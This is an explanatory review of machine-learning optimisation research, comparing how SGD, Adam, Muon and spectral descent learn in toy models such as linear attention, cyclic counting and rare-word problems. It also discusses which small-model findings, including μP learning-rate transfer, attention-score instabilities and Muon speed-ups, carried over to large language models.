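The network also used more heads than it needed. All eight heads in its second layer behaved to some extent like induction heads. The strongest head alone reached about 98 per cent accuracy, and so did the other seven together. Removing a single head can therefore make it look unimportant when others do the same job. Singh and colleagues then trained networks with only one second-layer head active from the start, and these also learned the task, but later. Since different numbers of heads can solve the task, the optimiser could influence how many take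 part.

### Linear attention learns one head at a time

The softmax makes the equations for ordinary attention hard to solve. Zhang and colleagues (2025) removed it and derived the training dynamics for in-context linear regression. Dragutinović and colleagues build on these equations to compare gradient flow with spectral descent.

Each sequence contains $N$ examples, and each example is an input vector $x_n$ with an output $y_n = w^\top x_n$. The vector $w$ is new for every sequence. The model then receives another input, $x_q$, and has to predict $w^\top x_q$, so it must work out $w$ from the examples. With $H$ heads, its prediction is

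$$\hat y = \sum_{i=1}^{H} v_i \Big(\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N} y_n x_n^\top\Big) k_i\, q_i^\top x_q .$$

The bracket holds the correlation between inputs and outputs in the sequence. Each head has a key vector $k_i$, which selects one direction of this correlation, and a query vector $q_i$, which selects one direction of the new input. The number $v_i$ is the head's value weight.

The inputs vary more in some directions than in others. Let $\lambda_j$ be the variance along direction $j$, which is an eigenvalue of the inputs' covariance matrix. To make the problem solvable, suppose there is one head for each direction, already pointing along it, and that the head's key, query and value weights all start at the same small number $\epsilon$. They then stay equal, and for very long sequences the common weight $v_j$ follows

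$$\frac{dv_j}{dt} = \lambda_j^2\, v_j^2\,(1 - \lambda_j v_j^3).$$

The head's strength is the product of its three weights, $v_j^3$, and it ends at $1/\lambda_j$. While the weight is small, the equation is close to $dv_j/dt = \lambda_j^2 v_j^2$, so the plateau lasts about

$$T_j \approx \frac{1}{\lambda_j^2\,\epsilon}.$$

Gradient flow therefore learns the head for the highest-variance direction first, then the head for the next-highest, with a plateau before each. The length of these plateaus depends much more on the size of the starting weights than in a two-layer linear network, because three weights have to grow together, which makes growth near zero slower than exponential. Making the starting weights ten times smaller makes the plateaus ten times longer, whereas in the two-layer network it only adds a fixed time for each mode.

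Under spectral descent, all three weights of every unfinished head grow at a rate of one. Dragutinović and colleagues prove that the strength of head $j$ is then

$$\min\big(t^3,\ 1/\lambda_j\big),$$

so the head finishes at time $\lambda_j^{-1/3}$. For example, take two directions with variances 8 and 1, and start every weight at 0.01. The table gives the time at which each head reaches half its final strength.

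| Variance $\lambda$ | Final strength | Gradient flow | Spectral flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.125 | 1.5 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 1 | 99 | 0.78 |

Only the ratios are comparable between the two optimisers. The second head takes about 65 times as long to learn as the first under gradient flow, and twice as long under spectral flow. When the first head is half learned, the second has reached about a millionth of its final strength under gradient flow and 6 per cent under spectral flow.

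By the theorem, spectral descent removes the long gaps between heads in linear attention but keeps the order in which they finish, whereas it reversed the order of the modes in the linear network. The strength with the smallest target finishes first in both models, but in linear attention the final strength is $1/\lambda$, so the smallest target belongs to the highest-variance direction.

The exponent of −1/3 applies only in the limit of long sequences. With $N$ examples, the final strength is

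$$\frac{1}{\lambda_j\big(1 + (1 + \operatorname{tr}\Lambda/\lambda_j)/N\big)},$$

where $\operatorname{tr}\Lambda$ is the sum of all the variances. The finishing time is the cube root of this strength. For $N = 20$, the two heads in the example finish at about 0.48 and 0.87, compared with 0.50 and 1 for very long sequences.

As in the linear network, gradient flow can produce the assumed alignment by itself, but spectral descent cannot. The proof also groups the weights of all heads into three small matrices before orthogonalising them, which changes the path of spectral descent but not of gradient flow. Dragutinović and colleagues ran simulations without these assumptions, and the heads still grew together. In a simulation with 20 heads and only two directions to learn, gradient descent used as many heads as the task required, while the spectral method used all 20.

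### Counting round a cycle

If related patterns end up in separate heads, the network might not learn what they have in common. Dragutinović and colleagues tested this with a two-layer transformer that had ordinary softmax attention and two heads per layer. It learned to count round a cycle of eight numbers in steps of a fixed size, or skip. With a skip of 3, for example, a sequence runs 1, 4, 7, 2, 5, 8, 3, 6 and then repeats. The training sequences used skips of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, which covered 1 and 3 in both directions but 2 only forwards. The test used −2.

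The network trained with SGD predicted the −2 sequences almost as well as the 2 sequences. The network trained with Muon learned all the training skips but did poorly on −2. As the theory suggests, SGD's solution had weights that were close to low rank and relied more on one head, while Muon's used both heads more equally. Holding out −1 instead of −2, or using three or four heads per layer, gave the same result.

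The rule that the SGD network learned is less clear. It could work out the skip from the last two numbers and add it again, or it could use an induction head to copy earlier numbers, because every sequence repeats. With a skip of −2, a sequence starting at 1 runs 1, 7, 5, 3, 1, so copying gives the right answer from the sixth number onwards. The sequences had 80 numbers, so either method would give a low average loss. SGD's success is therefore evidence that its network learned a rule that several skips share, but that rule may not be arithmetic. Muon's failure suggests that its network had learned neither method in a general form.

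The head-by-head theory does not fully explain why Muon failed to extrapolate, because Muon also failed with only one head per layer, when there was no second head to divide the skips between. Dragutinović and colleagues suggest that in that case the cause may lie within the head, where the key and query matrices multiply each other as in a deep linear network.

SGD's advantage was also fragile. Like Muon, SGD failed on the unseen skip when the researchers replaced squared error with cross-entropy, added layer normalisation, or added multilayer perceptrons after attention. All three are standard in language models. SGD also struggled when they reduced the rank of each head from 12 to 8 or 4. Adam and AdamW failed even in the original setting, so the experiment shows a larger difference between SGD and the other optimisers than between Muon and Adam.

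SGD and Muon were not tuned equally. SGD did not learn the task until its learning rate was five times as high in the first layer as in the second, while Muon used a single rate of 0.0003 throughout. The paper reports no search over Muon's learning rate for this task and no repeated runs with different seeds. Adding weight decay of 0.1 or 0.2 did not help Muon, but a different learning rate might. Every experiment in the paper ran within minutes on a single GPU, and the researchers say their work does not settle how Muon behaves at larger scale.

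They also tried to restore the missing order by changing the data. In one schedule, they trained with Muon on skips 1 and −1 first, added 3 and −3 at step 10,000, and added 2 at step 20,000. None of the four schedules helped Muon with −2. Ordering the examples apparently does not replace gradual growth in the weights, perhaps because Muon still updates all the heads at once.

Controlling the weights directly worked better. The researchers trained with AdamW but switched on one head at a time and, within each head, one row of the key and query matrices at a time. The network then did better on −2 than with ordinary AdamW. This is the most direct evidence that the order in which weights grow affects what the network learns, because the optimiser and the data stayed the same. But the improvement depended strongly on the learning rate, and Muon's orthogonalisation step prevented the same test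 with that optimiser.

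## Can toy models explain why Adam and Muon beat SGD on language?

SGD beat Adam and Muon in the counting experiment, yet almost nobody trains language models with it. *Why Transformers Need Adam* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that SGD with momentum performed about as well as Adam on two convolutional image networks, but much worse on GPT-2 and BERT, two transformers trained on text.

Language models differ from image networks in architecture, data and the number of possible outputs (tens of thousands of tokens for a language model). In a small model, researchers can remove these differences one at a time.

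### A transformer without text

Ahn, Yun and colleagues (2023), in *Linear attention is (maybe) all you need (to understand transformer optimization)*, removed nearly all of them at once. Their model has three layers of linear attention, with no softmax and no multilayer perceptrons. It sees 20 examples of a random linear rule with five input numbers, then predicts the output for a new input. They chose the best of ten learning rates for each optimiser and ran six seeds.

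Adam's training loss still fell faster than SGD's. The gap therefore doesn't require softmax, text or a large vocabulary. It also widened as the number of layers increased from two to eight, so depth seems to contribute.

The linear model also reproduced a difference in curvature between SGD and Adam seen in full transformers. Curvature is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move, and it differs between directions. In full transformers, the ratio of the highest curvature to the median was 1.4 to 3.5 times as large along SGD's path as along Adam's. In the linear model it was 1.6 to 9.6 times as large, with wide variation between runs. This makes the model a promising place to look for why Adam beats SGD, but reproducing the same behaviour does not identify the cause, and Ahn and colleagues say their findings lack a solid theoretical foundation.

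Experiments provide evidence against the older explanation that SGD struggles because transformer gradients contain frequent extreme values. Making some inputs much longer than others produced more extreme gradients and slowed both SGD and Adam, but Adam's relative advantage stayed about the same. Earlier experiments had already found a gap between the two when every step used all the data, which removes sampling noise.

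### Two words, one a hundred times rarer

In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) attribute Adam's advantage to word frequencies. They trained a small GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and sorted the tokens by frequency into ten groups, each covering about a tenth of the data. SGD made little or no progress on the rarest groups, while Adam made progress on all of them.

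A problem with two words shows why. Give each word one weight, which measures the model's error on that word and starts at 1. If one word is a hundred times rarer than the other, we can write the average loss, up to a constant factor, as

$$L = \tfrac12 w_1^2 + \tfrac12\,(0.01)\,w_2^2 .$$

Gradient descent with a step size of 1 removes the frequent word's error in one step. The rare word's error shrinks by only 1 per cent per step, so it takes 69 steps to halve and 229 to fall to a tenth. Raising the step size barely helps, because above 2 the frequent word's error grows at every step. Sign descent ignores the factor of 0.01. With a step size of 0.1, it removes both errors in ten steps. (Like spectral descent, it can keep overshooting, so in practice the learning rate has to shrink.)

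With only two words, learning the rare one slowly hardly affects the average loss, because gradient descent removes 99 per cent of that loss in its first step. Real text, however, has many rare words. By Zipf's law, the $k$th most common word has a frequency roughly proportional to $1/k$. In a vocabulary of 50,000 words, those outside the top 1,000 make up about a third of the text, although even the most common of them occurs only once in about 11,000 words. If each word in the vocabulary has its own weight, as in the example, half of the loss remains after 50 steps of gradient descent, 29 per cent after 500 and 11 per cent after 5,000, whereas sign descent still finishes in ten steps.

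Kunstner and colleagues proved a similar result for cross-entropy in a linear model where each context is always followed by the same word. Under gradient flow, the loss on a word with frequency $\pi$ falls like $1/(\pi t)$, so a word a hundred times rarer takes a hundred times as long to reach the same loss. Under sign descent, the loss on every word falls exponentially at the same rate. They note that this setting favours sign descent because each context has its own weights.

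### Creating the gap on purpose

If frequency causes the gap, making the classes in an image dataset unequal in size should produce a gap there too. Kunstner and colleagues kept the ten digits of MNIST, with about 5,000 images each, and added about 10,000 new classes of five images each. They made the new classes by copying digits and stamping a barcode in the corner. Gradient descent and Adam both fit ordinary MNIST easily. On the altered version, gradient descent made almost no progress on the new classes, which were half of the data, while Adam learned both halves. These runs used all the data at every step, so small batches missing the rare classes can't explain the difference.

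A linear classifier on random inputs showed the same pattern, even though the inputs had no relation to the labels. But unequal class frequencies alone do not produce this pattern. When all the inputs are nearly orthogonal, gradient descent fits common and rare classes equally fast, because examples of a common class no longer share weights and their gradients do not reinforce one another.

Two further experiments support the explanation. Giving rare classes more weight in the loss improved SGD. In a small transformer with only its last layer trained, momentum and a fixed step length both helped, but taking the sign of the gradient narrowed the gap between common and rare words far more. This suggests that SGD's main problem is the direction of its steps rather than their length.

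The evidence that frequency can cause a gap is strong. But the linear transformer of Ahn and colleagues also shows a gap, and it has no words or classes, so something else must be able to cause one too.

### Unequal curvature

The two-word loss has a curvature of 1 along one weight and 0.01 along the other. Gradient descent is slow because it has to use one learning rate for both. Rare words are therefore one cause of a more general problem, uneven curvature, which could also come from the architecture.

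Kunstner and colleagues show how word frequency creates unequal curvature in a softmax model. Once the model starts to predict a word in the right contexts, both the gradient and the curvature for that word's output weights are roughly proportional to the word's frequency. Because Adam divides by the size of the gradient, it also approximately corrects for the curvature.

Zhang and colleagues looked at the architecture instead. They estimated curvature across whole networks and found similar distributions in convolutional networks and transformers. They then examined each block of weights separately, such as the embeddings or one layer's query matrix, and found that the distributions varied much more between blocks in the transformers. An average measure of the difference between blocks was about 0.1 for the convolutional networks, 53 for BERT and 83 for GPT-2.

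To test whether this matters, they built two quadratic problems, each with nine weights in three blocks. Both have the same nine curvatures, arranged differently. The last two columns of the table show how many steps gradient descent needs to halve the error in its slowest direction, with the best possible learning rates.

| Problem | Curvatures in the three blocks | One learning rate for all | One learning rate per block |
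|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal blocks | (1, 2, 3), (99, 100, 101), (4998, 4999, 5000) | about 1,730 | 1 |
| Similar blocks | (1, 99, 4998), (2, 100, 4999), (3, 101, 5000) | about 1,730 | about 1,730 |

Using a separate learning rate for each block helps a lot when the curvature differs between blocks, but not at all when it varies just as much within each block. Adam doesn't find the best rates, but it was still much faster than gradient descent when the blocks differed and about as fast when they were similar.

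Adam has a learning rate for each weight, but these did not correct the differences in curvature within a block. Zhang and colleagues had mixed the directions within each block, so no single weight corresponded to a single curvature. In the problem with unequal blocks, Adam's rescaling increased the ratio of highest to lowest curvature within each block by factors of 7 to 19. *On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers* (2026) similarly reports that Adam improves as differences in curvature line up better with individual weights. On random quadratic problems, Adam does worse than gradient descent.

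The simulation is better evidence than the accompanying theorem. Zhang and colleagues estimate from the theorem that Adam could be about five times faster on the unequal blocks. Their estimate treats the curvature ratio within every block as about 1, but the ratio in the first block is 3. Correcting this reduces the estimated advantage to less than twofold.

They also tested real networks. When they rescaled the layers of a four-layer perceptron on MNIST to make its blocks less alike, SGD fell further behind Adam. SGD also lagged on MLP-Mixer, an image network with unequal blocks but no attention. When they fine-tuned a pretrained GPT-2, whose blocks differed much less than those of an untrained GPT-2, SGD was slower than Adam but reached a similar loss.

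A transformer trained on balanced image classes could distinguish between the two explanations, since it has unequal blocks but no rare classes. However, the published results conflict. Zhang and colleagues report that SGD does much worse than Adam on a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. Kunstner and colleagues found that the two performed similarly in that setting, with a gap appearing only when they made the classes imbalanced. Until someone finds out which difference in set-up is responsible, these results don't support one explanation over the other.

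### Rare facts and Muon

Neither explanation accounts for why Muon beats Adam, which already handles rare words when each has its own weights. Wang, Zhang and colleagues propose in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) that Muon has an advantage when many facts share the same weights.

Some toy models represent parts of a transformer as an associative memory, a matrix that turns a key vector into a value vector. The key might represent "the United Nations headquarters is located in" and the value "New York City". Each fact contributes one matrix, the outer product of its value and key, and the layer's weights are the sum of these matrices. If the keys are orthogonal to one another, and so are the values, each fact corresponds to one singular direction of the gradient, with a singular value that depends on how often the fact occurs. In that case, Muon initially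 learns rare facts as fast as common ones, as it does with the rare and common classes in the one-layer model.

Adam's behaviour depends on how the facts are spread over the weights. Suppose a two-by-two matrix has to store a common fact $C$ and a fact $R$ that is a hundred times rarer:

$$C = \tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad R = \tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1 & -1\\ -1 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

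From zero weights, gradient descent moves in the direction $C + 0.01R$, whose entries are 0.505 and 0.495. These are all positive, so sign descent adds the same amount to every weight. That step is a multiple of $C$, so the model learns nothing about the rare fact until it has almost learned the common one. Spectral descent moves in the direction $C + R$ and learns both facts at the same speed. Sign descent would do so too if each fact had its own weight. Wang and colleagues prove a more general result for a one-layer memory with unequal frequencies. In their model, Muon learns all classes evenly for any embeddings, while Adam can leave large differences between them.

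They then trained a transformer with 160 million parameters on web text, using Muon for some matrices and Adam for the rest. Earlier research suggests that facts are stored mainly in the value and output matrices of attention and in the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), while the query and key matrices determine which tokens the model attends to. The table shows the validation loss after 10,000 steps.

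| Matrices trained with Muon | Validation loss | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.924 | 0% |
| Query and key | 3.893 | 9% |
| Value and output | 3.764 | 45% |
| Value, output and MLP | 3.586 | 94% |
| All | 3.565 | 100% |

The query and key matrices have as many weights as the value and output matrices, so the number of weights does not explain the difference. The results were similar with another type of MLP and in a model with 700 million parameters. These results fit the theory, but the matrices also differ in ways unrelated to storing facts. A separate task with common and rare facts tests the idea more directly. Both optimisers learned the common facts well, but Muon learned the rare ones better than Adam. If the explanation is right, making all the facts equally common should remove most of Muon's lead.

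### Small batches close the gap

All these explanations assume that SGD is a poor optimiser for language models. Two studies from 2025 found that this depends on the batch size, the number of training sequences used in each step.

In *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) trained a 30-million-parameter model on 600 million tokens at batch sizes from 1 to 4,096. They tuned SGD, Adam, Muon and Adafactor (a version of Adam that needs less memory) separately at each batch size. All four reached a similar loss at batch size 1. As the batch grew, all four got worse and the gaps between them widened.

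They then trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens. SGD with batch size 1 and no momentum matched AdamW with batch size 512. However, they tried four learning rates for SGD and used published default settings for AdamW. When they tuned the learning rate for both on a smaller model with 124 million parameters, SGD was slightly worse.

Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025), in *Is your batch size the problem?*, obtained similar results using SGD with momentum. In a model with 160 million parameters, tuned SGD matched Adam at a batch size of 64 and fell well behind at 1,024. SGD ended slightly ahead of Adam in models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters, trained with batches of 8 and 16 sequences.

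Both groups kept the amount of text fixed when they compared batch sizes, so a smaller batch meant more steps. Marek and colleagues' 1.3-billion-parameter model took about 4.9 million steps at batch size 1 and 9,500 at batch size 512. Srećković and colleagues tested whether the extra steps explained SGD's success. At a fixed batch size, the gap between SGD and Adam shrank as training went on, and SGD could eventually match Adam if the batch was small enough. Large-batch SGD therefore seems able to learn language, but slowly.

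Small batches are often impractical, though. In Marek and colleagues' experiments, the hardware did 30 to 70 per cent less useful computation per second at batch sizes of 1 and 2. Training on a large cluster can require batches of millions of tokens to use the hardware fully, and SGD does worst at such large batch sizes.

### Which explanations survive?

Extreme gradient noise does not explain why Adam and Muon beat SGD on language. If it did, SGD should do worse with small batches, which make gradients noisier, but it does better.

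Word frequency is a harder case. Following Kunstner and colleagues, Srećković and colleagues divided the tokens into ten frequency groups. With large batches, SGD did worse than Adam on every group, and the gap was largest for the rarest tokens. With small batches, SGD had no particular trouble with rare tokens. They argue that if frequency causes the problem, it should appear at any batch size, since the tokens are just as rare.

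The two-word example suggests that sign descent's advantage over gradient descent depends on batch size. When each batch has 101 words and contains the rare word once, averaging makes the rare word's gradient a hundred times smaller than the frequent word's. Gradient descent then needs 229 batches, or about 23,000 words, to cut the rare word's error to a tenth. With a batch size of one, there is no averaging, and gradient descent with a step size of 1 removes the error the first time the rare word appears, on average after 101 words. Sign descent with a step size of 0.1 needs ten appearances of the rare word, or about 1,000 words, with either batch size.

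Real text is less predictable because the same context can precede many different words, so small-batch SGD has to take small steps to average over them. Words also share most of their weights. Even so, the frequency argument fits a gap that closes at small batch sizes. It cannot explain the whole gap, because large-batch SGD was also behind on the most common tokens.

Unequal curvature likewise remains part of the explanation. Larger batches leave fewer steps for the same amount of text, so each step has to be longer. The direction with the highest curvature limits how long SGD's steps can be, but this limit matters less when SGD can take many short steps. Srećković and colleagues added noise to quadratic problems like those of Zhang and colleagues and varied its strength to imitate different batch sizes. The gap between Adam and SGD was largest when the blocks were unequal. But Adam benefited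 from larger batches whether or not the blocks were unequal, and SGD benefited in neither case, so unequal blocks increase the effect but are not its only cause.

They attribute the rest to how noise affects signs. Let $g$ be one entry of the true gradient, $\sigma$ the noise in that entry for a single example, and $B$ the batch size. If the noise is Gaussian, the average step of sign descent, as a fraction of a full step, is

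$$\operatorname{erf}\!\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{B}{2}}\;\frac{|g|}{\sigma}\right),$$

where erf is a function that rises almost in a straight line from zero and levels off at one. If the noise is a hundred times larger than the gradient, this fraction is 0.8 per cent for a batch of 1, 6 per cent for a batch of 64 and 25 per cent for a batch of 1,024. A single noisy example gives the right sign barely more than half the time, so most steps cancel. In SGD, a larger batch reduces the noise but leaves the average step unchanged.

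This explains why sign descent, and probably Adam, makes good use of large batches. It doesn't explain why SGD can't compensate with a higher learning rate. Explaining that still requires a limit on the step size, which frequency and curvature both provide. The explanations are therefore more complementary than the papers' disagreement suggests.

A further experiment by Srećković and colleagues supports this combination. At a batch size of 1,024, steps with Adam's direction and SGD's length worked about as well as Adam, while steps with SGD's direction and Adam's length worked about as well as SGD. As in the small transformer of Kunstner and colleagues, the direction mattered most.

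The associative-memory account of Muon has not been tested in a comparable way. Marek and colleagues found that Muon's advantage also disappears at batch size 1, but they did not measure rare facts separately. Their result does not rule the account out, because the dilution in the two-word example would also apply to facts.

### Faster learning or a different solution?

Most of this evidence concerns speed. The quadratic problems have only one minimum, so any two optimisers that converge reach the same solution. Ahn and colleagues compared training losses, and Kunstner and colleagues also deliberately focused on training loss. The experiments on language models compared losses after a fixed number of steps or tokens.

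Developers usually stop training a language model long before it converges, so a model trained with large-batch SGD will predict rare words less accurately than one trained with Adam on the same text. Longer training might remove that difference, so comparing the models at equal loss is again the better test of inductive bias.

Srećković and colleagues' results at a batch size of 64 come close to such a comparison. SGD and Adam reached a similar overall loss, and SGD was not especially bad at rare tokens. This suggests that much of Adam's advantage on rare tokens is that it learns them faster. The results provide little evidence about how the two models respond to text unlike their training data.

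Wang and colleagues report that weight matrices trained with Muon have more even singular values than those trained with Adam. As in the experiments on modular addition, the update rule itself tends to produce this difference, so it doesn't establish that the models compute their answers differently. Comparing Muon with Adam at equal loss, on facts of different frequencies, would be a better test of that. The same test used to be difficult for SGD because it rarely reached Adam's loss on language, but the small-batch results make it possible.

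## Which toy-model conclusions have held in large models?

Conclusions from small models can carry over to large ones to different degrees. At best, a number measured in the small model, such as its best learning rate, also holds for the large one. Sometimes the numbers differ but the mechanism is the same, which researchers can check by intervening on the large model. In other cases, the two models share only a similar curve, such as accuracy that jumps late in training, and different causes can produce the same curve.

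A toy-model conclusion may also fail in large models because the toy model is atypical. Simon and colleagues expect a good theory of realistic networks to fail in many small, handcrafted cases.

The table lists the main claims, roughly from the best supported to the weakest.

| Conclusion from small models | Largest model tested (parameters) | What carried over |
|---|---|---|
| With the right scaling, the best learning rate doesn't change with width | 6.7 billion | the number, but probably not the original explanation |
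| Training fails when attention scores grow too large | 4.8 billion | the number and the mechanism |
| Networks store numbers as angles | about 8 billion | the representation, with different frequencies |
| Muon trains faster than AdamW | about 1.5 billion | the direction, with the size in dispute |
| Muon has less simplicity bias | 123 million | a pattern that fits the theory |
| Networks learn simple things first | 13 billion | a similar order, with an unknown cause |
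| Generalisation comes long after fitting | 7 billion | a similar-looking curve |

### Learning rates

The best learning rate normally changes with a network's size. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with SGD and varied its width (the number of units in each hidden layer). The best learning rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten between widths of 256 and 8,192.

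A two-layer linear network shows why. Let the input and output be single numbers, so that a network of width $n$ computes $(V\cdot U)\,x$, where $U$ and $V$ are lists of $n$ weights. The standard method starts $U$ with variance 1 and $V$ with variance $1/n$. One step of SGD with learning rate 1 adds $\theta U$ to $V$ and $\theta V$ to $U$, where $\theta$ depends on the training example and the error. The output becomes

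$$(V\cdot U + \theta\,U\cdot U + \theta\,V\cdot V + \theta^2\,U\cdot V)\,x .$$

The term $U\cdot U$ is a sum of $n$ squares that average 1, so it is about $n$. The same step therefore changes the output by about $256\,\theta x$ in the narrow network and $8{,}192\,\theta x$ in the wide one.

The maximal update parametrisation, or μP, removes this dependence. It initialises $V$ with variance $1/n^2$, divides the learning rate of $V$ by $n$ and multiplies that of $U$ by $n$. Both middle terms are then approximately $\theta$ at any width, so one can tune a narrow network and copy its settings to a wide one. With Adam, μP makes the learning rate of the hidden layers inversely proportional to their width.

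In their best-controlled test, Yang and colleagues tuned a translation model with 40 million parameters either directly or by trying many more settings on a copy a quarter as wide, using the same amount of computation for each method. Over 25 repeats of each search, the median translation score was 35.33 with the narrow copy and 35.00 with direct tuning, and the narrow copy was much less likely to give a poor result. When they transferred the settings from the narrow copy without μP, training diverged.

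They also transferred settings from a 40-million-parameter model to a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. The search used 7 per cent as much compute as the large training run. The large model reached a validation loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a rerun with GPT-3's original settings. However, the rerun mistakenly used a different form of attention and had lower numerical precision, so better settings may not account for the whole improvement.

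The derivation of μP describes the first steps from random weights. In *Weight Decay may matter more than μP for Learning Rate Transfer*, Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025) checked whether its assumptions continue to hold in language models trained with AdamW. μP assumes that a layer's updates line up with its inputs better than its weights do, by a factor that grows with the square root of the width. In their measurements, this factor soon fell to about 1 in both narrow and wide networks. Reducing the learning rate in wide networks, as μP does, is therefore unjustified for most of training.

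Learning rates still transfer across widths because of weight decay. Once the shrinkage from a weight decay of $\lambda$ balances the growth from updates at a learning rate of $\eta$, each AdamW update changes the weights by a fraction proportional to $\sqrt{\eta\lambda}$. If a network is made 16 times wider, μP divides $\eta$ by 16, which would make these relative changes four times smaller. Also multiplying $\lambda$ by 16, called independent weight decay, cancels the reduction.

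Learning rates carried over well with independent weight decay but poorly with standard weight decay in networks with up to a billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens. Kosson and colleagues conclude that μP mainly acts as a longer warm-up, a period of low learning rates at the start of training. A stronger explicit warm-up gave much of the same benefit. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) also cites research that finds μP effective mainly in early training unless one adjusts the weight decay.

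*A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) proves transfer in the sense that the best learning rate converges to a positive constant as width goes to infinity. This result doesn't explain why the best rate stays stable in a long run at finite width, where weight decay seems to be the main cause.

Two networks can have the same best learning rate and still learn different functions. Yang and colleagues point out that their method would be useless if small and large networks learned the same function, because nobody would need the large one. The best settings stop changing at a modest width, while the function the network learns continues to improve, and they had no explanation for this difference. A small model's success in predicting a large model's best settings is therefore weak evidence that it can also predict what the large model will learn.

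### Instabilities

Large training runs sometimes fail in ways that small runs with the same settings do not. Wortsman, Liu and colleagues found that small transformers fail in the same ways if the learning rate is high enough (*Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, 2023).

One such failure had occurred in an image model with 22 billion parameters. Doubling both a query and a key quadruples their attention score. When the scores become very large, the softmax puts almost all its weight on a single token and training diverges. Normalising queries and keys before multiplying them fixed the problem in the image model and worked equally well in small models.

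Wortsman and colleagues then predicted a failure in a larger model. Every run whose largest attention score exceeded about 10,000 had diverged. They fitted a curve to the smaller models, which implied that a model with 4.8 billion parameters would exceed this level at a learning rate of 0.01 without normalisation. When they trained that model, it diverged, and its largest score was close to the predicted value.

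To test whether large scores themselves cause the damage, they also imposed such scores on a network with 10 million parameters. The loss began to worsen at scores of around 1,000, and at 10,000 it was higher than that of a model with no attention or multilayer perceptrons. This result and the successful prediction are together the strongest evidence of transfer in this area, because they cover both the number and the mechanism.

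The constant $\epsilon$ in Adam's denominator, which affects slingshots and confidence on modular addition, also matters in large models. Gradients shrank as the models grew, and in a 4.8-billion-parameter model with a learning rate of 0.3 they fell to about the default $\epsilon$ of $10^{-8}$, so Adam's steps became too small. Lowering $\epsilon$ to $10^{-15}$ improved the loss, and raising it to $10^{-6}$ made training diverge.

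Wortsman and colleagues tested μP as well. It kept the best learning rate stable as the models grew, but it didn't lower the loss or make the models more tolerant of a badly chosen rate.

A later report on the language model *YuLan-Mini* (2024) confirms that normalising queries and keys prevents attention scores from exploding, although the normalisation increased training time by 34 per cent. Wortsman and colleagues studied slow divergence, not the sudden spikes that also occur in large runs. Their small models were ordinary transformers trained on web text, so they have much more in common with large language models than deep linear networks or networks trained on modular addition do.

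### Numbers as angles

Language models also represent numbers with waves, although they are trained mainly to predict text. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) examined three models with about 6 to 8 billion parameters. They found that the models place the numbers from 0 to 99 along a helix, which combines a straight line with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. By intervening on the models' internal signals, they confirmed that the models use this helix to add.

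The sum 37 + 48 shows how this can work. On the circle with period 10, 37 is at 0.7 of a turn and 48 is at 0.8. These add up to 1.5 turns, which ends at the position of 5, the last digit of the answer. The straight line gives the sum's approximate size, which distinguishes 85 from 75 and 95.

A network trained on addition modulo 113 doesn't need the linear component, because its answers wrap around. Its frequencies are arbitrary, and networks with different seeds can learn different ones. The periods in language models match the decimal system, which suggests they come from the way people write numbers.

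In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that they had fine-tuned on addition. Its multilayer perceptrons mainly used low-frequency Fourier features to estimate the size of the answer, while its attention layers mainly used high-frequency ones to work out remainders, such as whether the answer was odd or even. A model trained on addition from scratch used only low-frequency features and was less accurate, but its accuracy recovered when they gave it the pretrained model's embeddings. The useful features therefore came from learning to predict text.

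The wave representation of numbers has carried over well to large models, but the evidence that the algorithm has is weaker. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that language models use the clock algorithm, but the pizza algorithm also produces waves in $a+b$, so finding those waves does not show which algorithm a model uses. These studies also compared models and tasks, not optimisers, so we cannot infer from them whether Adam and Muon would lead to different representations.

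### How much faster is Muon at scale?

Researchers measure an optimiser's speed-up by how many times as much computation AdamW needs to reach the same loss. The published figures for Muon differ. *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) reported a twofold speed-up for models with 400 million to 1.5 billion parameters, according to *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Wen and colleagues (2025) compared Muon with a carefully tuned AdamW and found a speed-up of at most 1.4 times, which fell to 1.1 times in a model with 1.2 billion parameters.

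These speed-up figures depend on very small differences in loss. Qiu and colleagues note that a language model's loss can fall as slowly as compute to the power −0.05. At that rate, a twofold speed-up corresponds to a loss 3.4 per cent lower, a 1.4-fold speed-up to 1.7 per cent, and a 1.1-fold speed-up to 0.5 per cent. A slightly mistuned learning rate for either optimiser can therefore create or hide most of the measured speed-up.

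Qiu and colleagues suspected that the conflicting results came mainly from how researchers choose settings for models too large to tune. They worked out how μP applies to Muon and to two related optimisers, Shampoo and SOAP. Muon's learning rate should be proportional to $\sqrt{d_{\text{out}}/d_{\text{in}}}$, where $d_{\text{out}}$ and $d_{\text{in}}$ are the numbers of outputs and inputs of the weight matrix, so the learning rate stays the same when both grow by the same factor. They also made weight decay inversely proportional to width.

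With these rules, all three optimisers were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW in models from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With the standard scaling, their advantage quickly disappeared as the models grew. Poor settings in the larger models may explain at least part of the decline in other studies. Better scaling does not explain the twofold figure, because Liu and colleagues scaled Muon's learning rate by a rule that Qiu and colleagues consider incorrect. A less well-tuned AdamW is one possible reason for the larger gap.

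*Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026) reports that in Muon runs, the best learning rate transferred approximately across widths under one version of μP, but did not transfer across depths under another. Comparisons of deeper models therefore also depend on which version researchers use.

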